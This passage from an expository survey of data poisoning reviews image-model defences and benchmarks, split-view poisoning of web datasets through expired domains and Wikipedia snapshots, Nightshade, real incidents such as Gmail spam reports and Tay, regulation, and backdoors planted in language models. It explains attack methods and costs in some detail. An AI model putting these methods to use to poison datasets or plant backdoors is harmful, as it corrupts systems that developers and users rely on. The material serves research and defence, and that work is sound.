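Filtering is easier when the victim reuses a trained network. De Gaspari and colleagues' filter, which compares examples with class averages at many depths of the network, cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to about 4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. In the same setting, EPIC stopped every attack but lowered accuracy from 89% to 73% or less. The filter needs a network trained beforehand, so it does not yet work for training from scratch.

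### Changing the training or the images

A developer can limit the effect of poison instead of searching for it. Differentially private training clips gradients and adds random noise to them, so that no single example has much influence on the weights. Geiping and colleagues tested a simplified version, which clips the gradient of each batch instead of each example, and found it the only existing defence that was even partly effective. To bring the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10, they had to add so much noise that accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the amount of noise could also add it while designing the poison and regain some of the lost success.

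Adversarial training was developed to defend against evasion attacks. Before each training step, it adds to every image the small change that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered images. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the training data poisoned and ε = 16. Gradient matching succeeded 95% of the time against ordinary training and never against adversarial training.

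The defence was much weaker once the attacker expected it. When Zhang and colleagues designed new poison on an adversarially trained surrogate, the success rate rose to 62.5%. On TinyImageNet, the original attack still worked 32.5% of the time and the adapted one 97.5%. The adapted poison succeeded in only 40% of trials against ordinary training on CIFAR-10, so an attacker has to guess which kind of training the victim will use. The length of training also mattered, as one poisoned dataset never worked on networks trained for 40 epochs but worked on all of those trained for 80.

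Another approach keeps every image but removes fine detail, and with it most of the poison. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, compare several such methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison:

| Defence | Success of gradient matching | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 94.8% |
| EPIC | 10% | 85.1% |
| Friendly Noise | 0% | 91.2% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.0% |
| PureGen, diffusion model | 0% | 90.9% |
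| PureGen, energy-based model | 1% | 93.0% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.8% |

Friendly Noise adds a small amount of noise to every image. PureGen uses a generative model to refine each image over hundreds of steps until it looks typical of natural images. Branch and colleagues' PureVQ-GAN does this in one pass, which makes it more than 50 times faster. It converts an image into a grid of codes, each chosen from a learned list of 512, and reconstructs the image from them. The list is good enough to produce a recognisable picture but too coarse to preserve the attacker's precise changes. Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the poisoned dataset itself, so the developer does not need a clean one.

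Ordinary JPEG compression stopped the attack as well as PureVQ-GAN did, but lowered accuracy by less than three points more. Many websites recompress uploaded photographs, which might weaken this kind of poison before anyone collects it, depending on the compression strength.

These defences reduce accuracy far less than differential privacy does, but the tests cover only small images and an attacker who did not expect the defences. Branch and colleagues did not try poison designed to survive compression or redrawing. Random cropping and flipping also looked like a fairly good defence until Geiping and colleagues built them into the attack.

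## 2020–2021: A common benchmark tests the published attacks

By 2020, papers on clean-label attacks had reported success rates of 60%, 90% and 100%, but almost no two of these figures came from the same kind of test. Zhu and colleagues limited the size of the perturbations, while Shafahi and colleagues set no limit in their fine-tuning tests. Both groups ran only 30 to 50 trials in these tests, mostly on a single pair of classes. Neither used data augmentation, and both pretrained their networks with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, although most developers of image networks used plain gradient descent with momentum.

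Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt both attacks in one framework, along with two backdoor attacks that use correctly labeled poison. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) altered images to make them hard to classify, then added a small patch so that the network learned to rely on it. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) used feature collision to make ordinary-looking images match the features of images that carry the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data.

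### One change at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced a setup from each original paper, but ran 100 trials (fewer in some later tests) with random targets and classes. They then changed the setup and measured the success rate again. The standard error is at most about 5 percentage points.

| Setup | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
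| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Augmentation and ordinary gradient descent | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| ε = 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Architecture the attacker had not used | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

(The appendix gives 12% instead of 19% for Convex Polytope with augmentation.)

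The second row combines several changes. When the researchers added augmentation but kept Adam, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and Convex Polytope 37%. Ordinary gradient descent therefore made only Convex Polytope less effective, although the paper describes networks trained this way as harder to poison in general. Augmentation also helped raise the AlexNet's accuracy from 74% to 86% and ResNet-18's from 87% to 95%, so some of the original success may have come from attacking weak models.

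Feature collision did no better against ResNet-18 when the attacker designed the poison on that network than when the attacker designed it on AlexNet. Its failure on an unseen architecture is therefore little evidence of whether knowing the victim's architecture helps. For the hidden-trigger attack, the drop from 18% to 2% suggests that this knowledge did help.

Mirroring the target is a mild test because photographs of a real object vary much more in angle and lighting. Both attacks were designed for one exact image, unlike Aghakhani and colleagues' version, which was designed for several photographs.

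The perturbation bound matters because some of the supposedly clean images were visibly damaged. One feature-collision poison, made from an image of a cat, was no longer recognisable, so a person checking the images might have caught some of the attacks counted in the 92% success rate.

The choice of classes mattered less than the researchers suggest. The original papers tested too few class pairs, but those pairs were not unusually easy. Feature collision succeeded on them 80% of the time and Convex Polytope 83%, slightly less often than on random pairs.

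The trigger's size and pattern both had a large effect on how often backdoor attacks succeeded. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time with an 8-by-8-pixel patch, about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, but 20% of the time with a 3-by-3 patch. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time with its own 3-by-3 patch, but 2% of the time with the hidden-trigger attack's pattern at the same size.

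### Transfer learning on the same images

Several of the reproduced "transfer learning" tests involved no new task. For feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the victim pretrained a model on all of CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on a poisoned copy of the same dataset. This amounts to letting the attacker alter the training set only for the last few epochs. The reproduction of Convex Polytope also took its fine-tuning images from the pretraining set. In the original experiments, Zhu and colleagues kept the two sets of images separate, but both came from the same ten classes.

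Schwarzschild and colleagues then pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Feature collision now succeeded 16% of the time, the hidden-trigger backdoor 25% and the clean-label backdoor 2%, while Convex Polytope's success rate rose to 100%. They concluded that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable than the original tests suggested.

That conclusion is doubtful because this test also switched every victim to ResNet-18. On a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, feature collision had succeeded only 4% of the time and the hidden-trigger backdoor 18%. All three attacks designed for transfer learning were somewhat more successful when the ResNet-18 was pretrained on separate data instead, though the increase for the hidden-trigger backdoor could be chance. This may be because an extractor that never learned to separate the ten classes leaves them closer together, which makes it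 easier to move a target across the boundary.

### The benchmark and its scores

The benchmark fixes ε at 8 and assigns the same random targets and base images to every attack. On CIFAR-10, each score comes from 100 trials per victim network. In the transfer test, the victim freezes an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisoned. The attacker has a ResNet-18 extractor, which the white-box victim also uses. The black-box score averages results from two other architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. In the from-scratch test, the attacker poisons 500 of 50,000 images, and the score averages results from all three architectures. All tests use data augmentation, and backdoor attacks may use a 5-by-5 patch.

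A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, with 250 poisoned images and, for from-scratch training, only 25 trials on a single architecture, VGG16.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, black-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
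| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

(For CIFAR-10 transfer, the appendix gives lower scores for every attack except Bullseye Polytope.)

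Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's extractor, but only 8.5% of the time against the two unseen networks. That is not far above the rate expected without any poison. Clean versions of those networks misclassified about 23% of test images, so if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.5% of random targets would get the attacker's label by accident. Even in this black-box test, the attacker had an extractor trained on the same data as the victim's, which a real outsider might not have.

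The TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not directly comparable because the poisons make up half of their class in TinyImageNet (250 of 500 images), compared with a tenth in the CIFAR-10 tests. This may partly explain why Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet but almost never on CIFAR-10. The network probably mattered too, since Geiping and colleagues had found that the same objective worked on a shallow network and failed on ResNet-18.

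Both backdoor attacks did badly throughout the benchmark, but newer designs soon did better. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues combined a hidden trigger with gradient matching, chose which images to poison, and retrained the surrogate while designing the poison. Theirs was the first hidden-trigger attack to work on networks trained from scratch, including on ImageNet. The attacker in *Narcissus* (2022) needs only representative images of the class that the trigger should produce, rather than knowledge of the whole training set, and poisons 0.05% of the training data. A low benchmark score for one attack at one time was therefore no evidence that the training method was safe.

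### Two sets of scores for *Witches' Brew*

Geiping and colleagues ran their attack on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark and reported average success rates of 30% to 41%, compared with the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured. Most of the difference comes from the surrogate models used to craft the poisons.

| Who ran the test, and surrogates used | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
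| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Geiping and colleagues, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 30% |
| Geiping and colleagues, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Geiping and colleagues, two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 41% |

With a single surrogate, the two groups' results disagree only on MobileNetV2. Neither paper explains the 11-point gap, which could be chance with 100 trials each, or the groups may have trained the victims differently. The 41% comes from an attacker who designed the poison on all three victim architectures, which raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. This experiment shows that one poisoned dataset can work on several known architectures, but it doesn't measure transfer to an unknown one.

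Even the 45% on ResNet-18 is half the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported for the same architecture and 1% poisoning rate. In that test, they allowed an ε of 16 instead of 8 and used ten targets instead of 100.

### The same rate at different dataset sizes

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether equal poisoning rates make results comparable. They kept the rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, leaving each attack's original setup otherwise unchanged.

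| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

A paper that used 500 images would have ranked Convex Polytope first and the clean-label backdoor last, while one that used 50,000 would have found the opposite. The backdoor seems to need several hundred examples before a network learns the patch. Convex Polytope may have weakened because a few poisons are enough to meet its objective of enclosing the target, so more poisons add little while the amount of clean data keeps growing.

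Using the same number of poisons would not have made the results comparable either, because Convex Polytope did worse as the count rose. The pattern changed again when all the attacks ran under the benchmark's transfer conditions. Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then fell to 4% with 500, and the clean-label backdoor's never exceeded 5%. Feature collision improved more predictably as the attacker added poison to a fixed set of 2,500 images. Its success rate rose from 22% with 25 poisons to 93% with 250, by which point the attacker had altered every image in the class.

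To estimate how much of a scraped dataset an outsider might poison, the researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and looked at the first 100 results. The largest single source supplied 5 to 14 images per class. This suggests that someone who controls one website might poison about a tenth of a class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, that is 0.01% of all images, less than the 0.05% to 0.1% altered in the ImageNet attacks in *Witches' Brew*.

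### What organisations feared and what researchers tested

Both Schwarzschild and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues cite a survey as evidence that industry fears poisoning more than other attacks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and four chose backdoored models. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one.)

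Poisoning came first, but with only about a third of the answers and a narrow lead for so small a sample. The sample also left out startups and consisted mostly of organisations in security-sensitive fields. Only five of the 28 organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that the fear of poisoning came partly from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. One financial company mentioned Tay by name. That kind of poisoning requires no optimised pixels, so the benchmark's low scores for clean-label attacks offered this company little reassurance.

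Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues later argued, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), that researchers had been studying the wrong attackers. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% covered only deep learning, 63% used images and only 20% included experiments on real systems. Because "black-box" had different meanings in different papers, the team recommended dropping the term and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system.

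Apruzzese and colleagues also argued that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, yet 27% of the papers did not mention cost. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, they reported finding no incident involving gradient computations in a public database of AI failures, but acknowledged that they could not prove their title's claim. Their case studies concern evasion, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning. The argument about cost does apply to poisoning, but mainly to optimised clean-label poison, because an attacker who can submit false labels or send emails full of ordinary words has a cheaper option. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, did find cases of poisoning in practice.

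*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, while 6.6% of respondents said their training data was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% allowed outsiders to access both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack requires. The paper also criticizes unrealistically high poisoning rates, but this criticism does not apply to the benchmark's attacks, which altered at most 1% of the data.

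Restricting access to the finished dataset does not keep out poison that entered at the source. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, so an attacker who poisoned one of those models could affect a company without touching its data.

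## 2021–2026: Poison in web datasets and deployed systems

The attacks on ImageNet would have been hard for an outsider to carry out, because they required supplying altered versions of about half the photographs in one class. In slides for the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) contrasted some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with almost no "real" attacks. He explained that researchers had concentrated on what an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry it out.

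By 2021, developers were training image models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, each paired with the text that appeared beside it. Nobody checks these pairs by hand, so an attacker has little need for carefully computed pixel changes. Getting a few bad pairs into the dataset is harder.

### Captions that nobody checks

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network $f$ and a text network $g$. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for images and text. Training raises the similarity $\langle f(a), g(b) \rangle$ between an image $a$ and its own caption $b$, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because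 the model was not trained on those particular classes.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes the first poisoning attack on a contrastive model trained on images and captions. The targeted version adds copies of one photograph to the training data, with captions that describe something else, such as a basketball game. A human reviewer would reject these pairs, but web datasets get only automatic cleaning, meant to remove duplicates and obvious errors. Carlini and Terzis say they needed no new technical ideas, and their attack closely resembles the 2017 attack on face recognition that used five mislabelled copies of a photograph.

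CLIP can fit a false image-caption pair by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the image with many different captions. Moving the image's embedding then fits all the false pairs, while the alternative requires changing the embedding of every caption.

They tested this on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. With three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, the model gave the target photograph the attacker's label, one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, 40% of the time. On a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Poisoning the dataset of 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP would take 4 million images at the 1% rate common in clean-label research, but 400 at 0.0001%.

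The backdoor version puts a small checkerboard patch on many different images and gives them captions that mention the target class. The patch covers about half a percent of an image. With 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%), about half of the test images carrying the patch got the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean images did not measurably fall. Training had made the patch a sign that two images belong together. Two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but with the patch on both it rose to 0.78. Dividing the increase by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity between clean images gives a score for the strength of the backdoor:

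$$z = \frac{0.78 - 0.10}{\sigma} \approx 5$$

The printed definition divides by the variance, but the reported scores only make sense if the divisor is the standard deviation. This score varies less between training runs than the success rate does. The lower variation mattered because measuring success rates at three poisoning rates had taken about 10,000 GPU-hours.

Carlini and Terzis used the score to test the effect of scale. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it began to weaken once the dataset grew beyond a million. So the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share, at least above some minimum. Larger models were also easier to poison. A network with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. However,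 the researchers could only scale the model and dataset down, because larger ones would have been too expensive to train repeatedly.

Later researchers returned to optimisation to make triggers stronger. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes triggers chosen by bilevel optimisation, as well as attacks on models that several parties train together. It argues that checking labels alone is not enough and new defences are needed, because these backdoors change how the model represents an image.

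### Changing a dataset after publication

Carlini and Terzis had assumed that the attacker could insert the pairs. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an attacker could do this without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. They found two weaknesses in how people distribute large datasets.

The publisher of a billion-image dataset usually releases only a list of links and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the images from the original websites, perhaps years later. By then, some of the sites' domain names will have expired, and anyone can register an expired name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different content.

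They measured how much of each dataset was exposed:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

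Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released because collecting it had taken nearly a year. Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, would have cost at most $60 a year.

To test whether people still download from expired links, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

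The owner of a domain can replace an image but not its caption, so this attacker has less freedom than the one Carlini and Terzis had assumed. This restriction is weak because an attacker can look for links that already have a suitable caption and put a different picture there, creating a mislabelled example. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, and training a CLIP-style model. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image as the intended object 60% of the time. In a second test, it made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They chose the links from domains costing up to $1,000 in total, so the $60 is the price of a certain quantity of images, not of a demonstrated attack.

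The other weakness affects datasets built from periodic snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia fairly quickly, but the official snapshots follow a predictable schedule. An edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimates ignore the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried this at scale. Those limits would affect an attacker much less if they targeted only a few obscure articles.

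Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already carried out such an attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 4 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They inspected a few thousand of these, and none looked malicious. That makes a large attack before late 2022 unlikely, but they could easily have missed a small one in a sample of that size.

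### Fixes and what they cost

The proposed fix for datasets distributed as links is for the publisher to list a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. The download software then discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted this fix, and Carlini and colleagues added the check as an option to the most popular download tool.

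A strict hash check discards many harmless images because websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The check would have discarded over 60% of the images still available, nearly all of them harmless. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design a picture to match it. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already on the page when the publisher first collected it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study, including one from the makers of the Falcon language models, still had no hashes.

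Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or delay the release of each snapshot and apply later corrections from trusted editors. Carlini and colleagues calculated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper appeared. Neither measure works for general web crawls, which have no trusted original and no editors to review changes.

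### Nightshade

Some people now poison web images openly. Nightshade is free software from a group at the University of Chicago, meant for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission. It targets text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which use an encoder to compress each training image into a smaller grid of numbers. The main part of the model learns to produce these grids from captions, without receiving the original pixels.

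Nightshade starts with a picture $x$ of one concept, such as a dog, and a reference picture $x_a$ of another, such as a cat. It then looks for a faint change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_a) \rVert \quad \text{subject to a limit on the visible difference}$$

where $F$ is the encoder. This is essentially feature collision against an encoder that is fixed and public. A person sees a dog captioned "dog", while the model learns to produce a compressed cat for that word.

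Fewer than 100 such images were enough to corrupt a single prompt in SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion originally trained on hundreds of millions of images. So few were enough because most concepts appear in only a tiny part of any dataset, and the poison has to outweigh only that part. Plain mislabelled pairs also worked, but took more images and were easy to filter out. The developers had added the poison while further training an existing SDXL model, which is easier than poisoning its original training. A company training from scratch on billions of images would have more clean images of dogs for the poison to outweigh.

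The effect also spread to related prompts, and poisoning many concepts at once made the whole model produce incoherent pictures. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) explains that the model has to align the relations between words with the relations between images, and each poisoned concept adds a contradiction. With too many contradictions, no good alignment exists, and even unpoisoned prompts give meaningless results.

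Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, tested Nightshade independently by fine-tuning a diffusion model on 10,000 images. With the standard Stable Diffusion encoder, the attack succeeded easily even at low poisoning rates. They then retrained only the encoder, using adversarial training so that small changes to an image no longer moved its compressed version far. With this encoder the attack mostly failed. It failed even with 100 poisoned images and changes of up to 15 (ε = 15), which are plainly visible and exceed the limit of 8 used in the encoder's training. Adversarial training usually makes classifiers less accurate, but here it did almost no harm to image quality, which improved slightly by most of their measures. Nightshade's success therefore depends heavily on the encoder, which a developer can replace.

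Filtering is another option. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, exploited the fact that Nightshade is public. Anyone can run it on ordinary pictures and collect as many examples of the poison as they like. LightShed learns from such examples to detect the perturbation, and it recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the steps. A network trained to ignore the picture's subject reconstructs the perturbation alone, a measure of its randomness determines whether to flag the image, and subtracting the reconstruction gives a cleaned copy:

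$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

This works because the perturbations from these tools are quite regular, which suggests that less predictable ones might be harder to remove.

A developer may not need a special tool to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This removed the perturbations across six protection schemes, and it beat LightShed and three other specialised methods where they compared them. More capable generators did better. Nightshade was not among the six, but the schemes rely on similarly faint perturbations. Pleimling and colleagues also tried and failed to design perturbations that would survive the treatment. Once an artist publishes a protected picture, people can use any later model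 to try to strip the protection. Running a large generator on billions of images would be expensive, so the method is better suited to someone who wants one artist's work than to a company filtering a crawl.

Developers now use vision-language models to write detailed captions for much of the data that trains image generators, which has opened another route for poisoning. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Nightshade, altered images slightly so that the captioning model described something that was not there. The developer's own software then produces the mislabelled pair. Against commercial captioning services whose workings the researchers could not inspect, the attack produced wrong captions more than 73% of the time. This figure does not measure damage to image generators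 trained on those captions.

According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*, people have downloaded Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze almost nine million times. This figure does not measure how many poisoned pictures have entered training sets, because it counts downloads and includes Glaze, which hides an artist's style without trying to corrupt the model. All the tests of Nightshade described here used models that researchers had trained themselves.

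### Attempts against systems in use

The clearest case of poisoning against a production system involves spam, as the earliest research did. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that groups of spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of their own spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The reports were used to train the filter, so the spammers could put false labels into its training data, which the attacker in the SpamBayes experiment could not do. Bursztein did not report whether the filter got worse, or by how much.

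Tay is the most famous example, but a much less certain one. Microsoft launched the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages that harmed the public and the company. Peter Lee, who then ran Microsoft's research division, said a coordinated attack had exploited a specific vulnerability, which he did not describe. Users could make Tay repeat their words on request, so some of the worst posts involved no learning. Others may have come from a model that had updated itself on the conversations. Microsoft never published enough to distinguish the two, so Tay shows the danger of hostile live input and only possibly the danger of poisoned training data.

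The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated its output at more than 3 million articles a year. The sites had few human readers, and the research group suggested they were meant for the crawlers that collect text for language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then asked ten chatbots about false stories from the network, and they repeated the stories a third of the time. Several cited Pravda pages as sources. Chatbots usually find the pages they cite through web search, and those pages may never have been in their training data.

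A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later in 2025 found a much smaller effect. Four chatbots repeated the disinformation in about 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in about 8%, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since NewsGuard asked about specific false claims that the network was known to promote. Neither study compared a model trained on Pravda articles with one trained without them. The articles may well be in some training sets, but the studies mainly measured the quality of search results.

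In January 2026 *The Register* reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign by anonymous people who said they worked in the AI industry. They hoped to make future models worse by asking website owners to direct AI crawlers to pages of computer code with subtle errors. The campaign targets training data, unlike the manipulation of search results. The report gave no evidence that any developer had trained on the pages or that they had made any model worse.

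The campaigners cited Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can poison a large language model. That finding concerns a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain is an indiscriminate attack. The training set contains so much correct code that 250 documents of faulty code would have hardly any effect. The experiments on image classifiers suggest that an indiscriminate attacker needs a substantial share of the data, and developers also filter code before they train on it.

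### Official guidance and law

Governments have begun to treat training data as a security concern. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance names both weaknesses from the 2023 study and recommends much the same remedies, such as publishing hashes for the images in a dataset and discarding images that don't match. It also advises organisations to record where their data came from and to use digital signatures to detect later changes. These recommendations are not binding, and they work best when a trustworthy version of the data existed to begin with, because a signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before the file was signed.

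Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of both training data and pretrained components. Pretrained components matter because many companies fine-tune models made by others. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no particular test, so its practical effect will depend largely on technical standards. The act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were not ready.

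## 2023–2026: Language models trained on poisoned text

A language model learns to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on far fewer, more carefully chosen examples. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good answers, and preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Developers rely on both to make a model useful and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

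Pretraining trains a model from scratch, the setting in which clean-label attacks on images worked least well. Text is much easier to poison than images because the "label" for each passage is the token that follows it, so whoever writes a document also chooses its labels. Without any bilevel optimisation, an attacker can write documents in which a trigger precedes the desired behaviour, much as the 2017 attackers put a patch on an image and changed its label. But nobody knew how many such documents it would take to affect a model trained on billions of others.

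### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Researchers started with fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than pretraining. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues on the instruction tuning of the language model T5. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat a word or phrase the attacker chose as negative.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on partly harmful data. The larger models were significantly more likely to pick up the harmful behaviour, even when very little of the data was harmful.

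In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues moved the attack to pretraining, poisoning 0.1% of the training data for models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data. According to Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived both instruction tuning and preference training, but one that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

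Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens. Developers usually give larger models more, and a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. If an attack needs a fixed 0.1% of the data, the attacker must supply more text as models grow, and the largest models would be the safest.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

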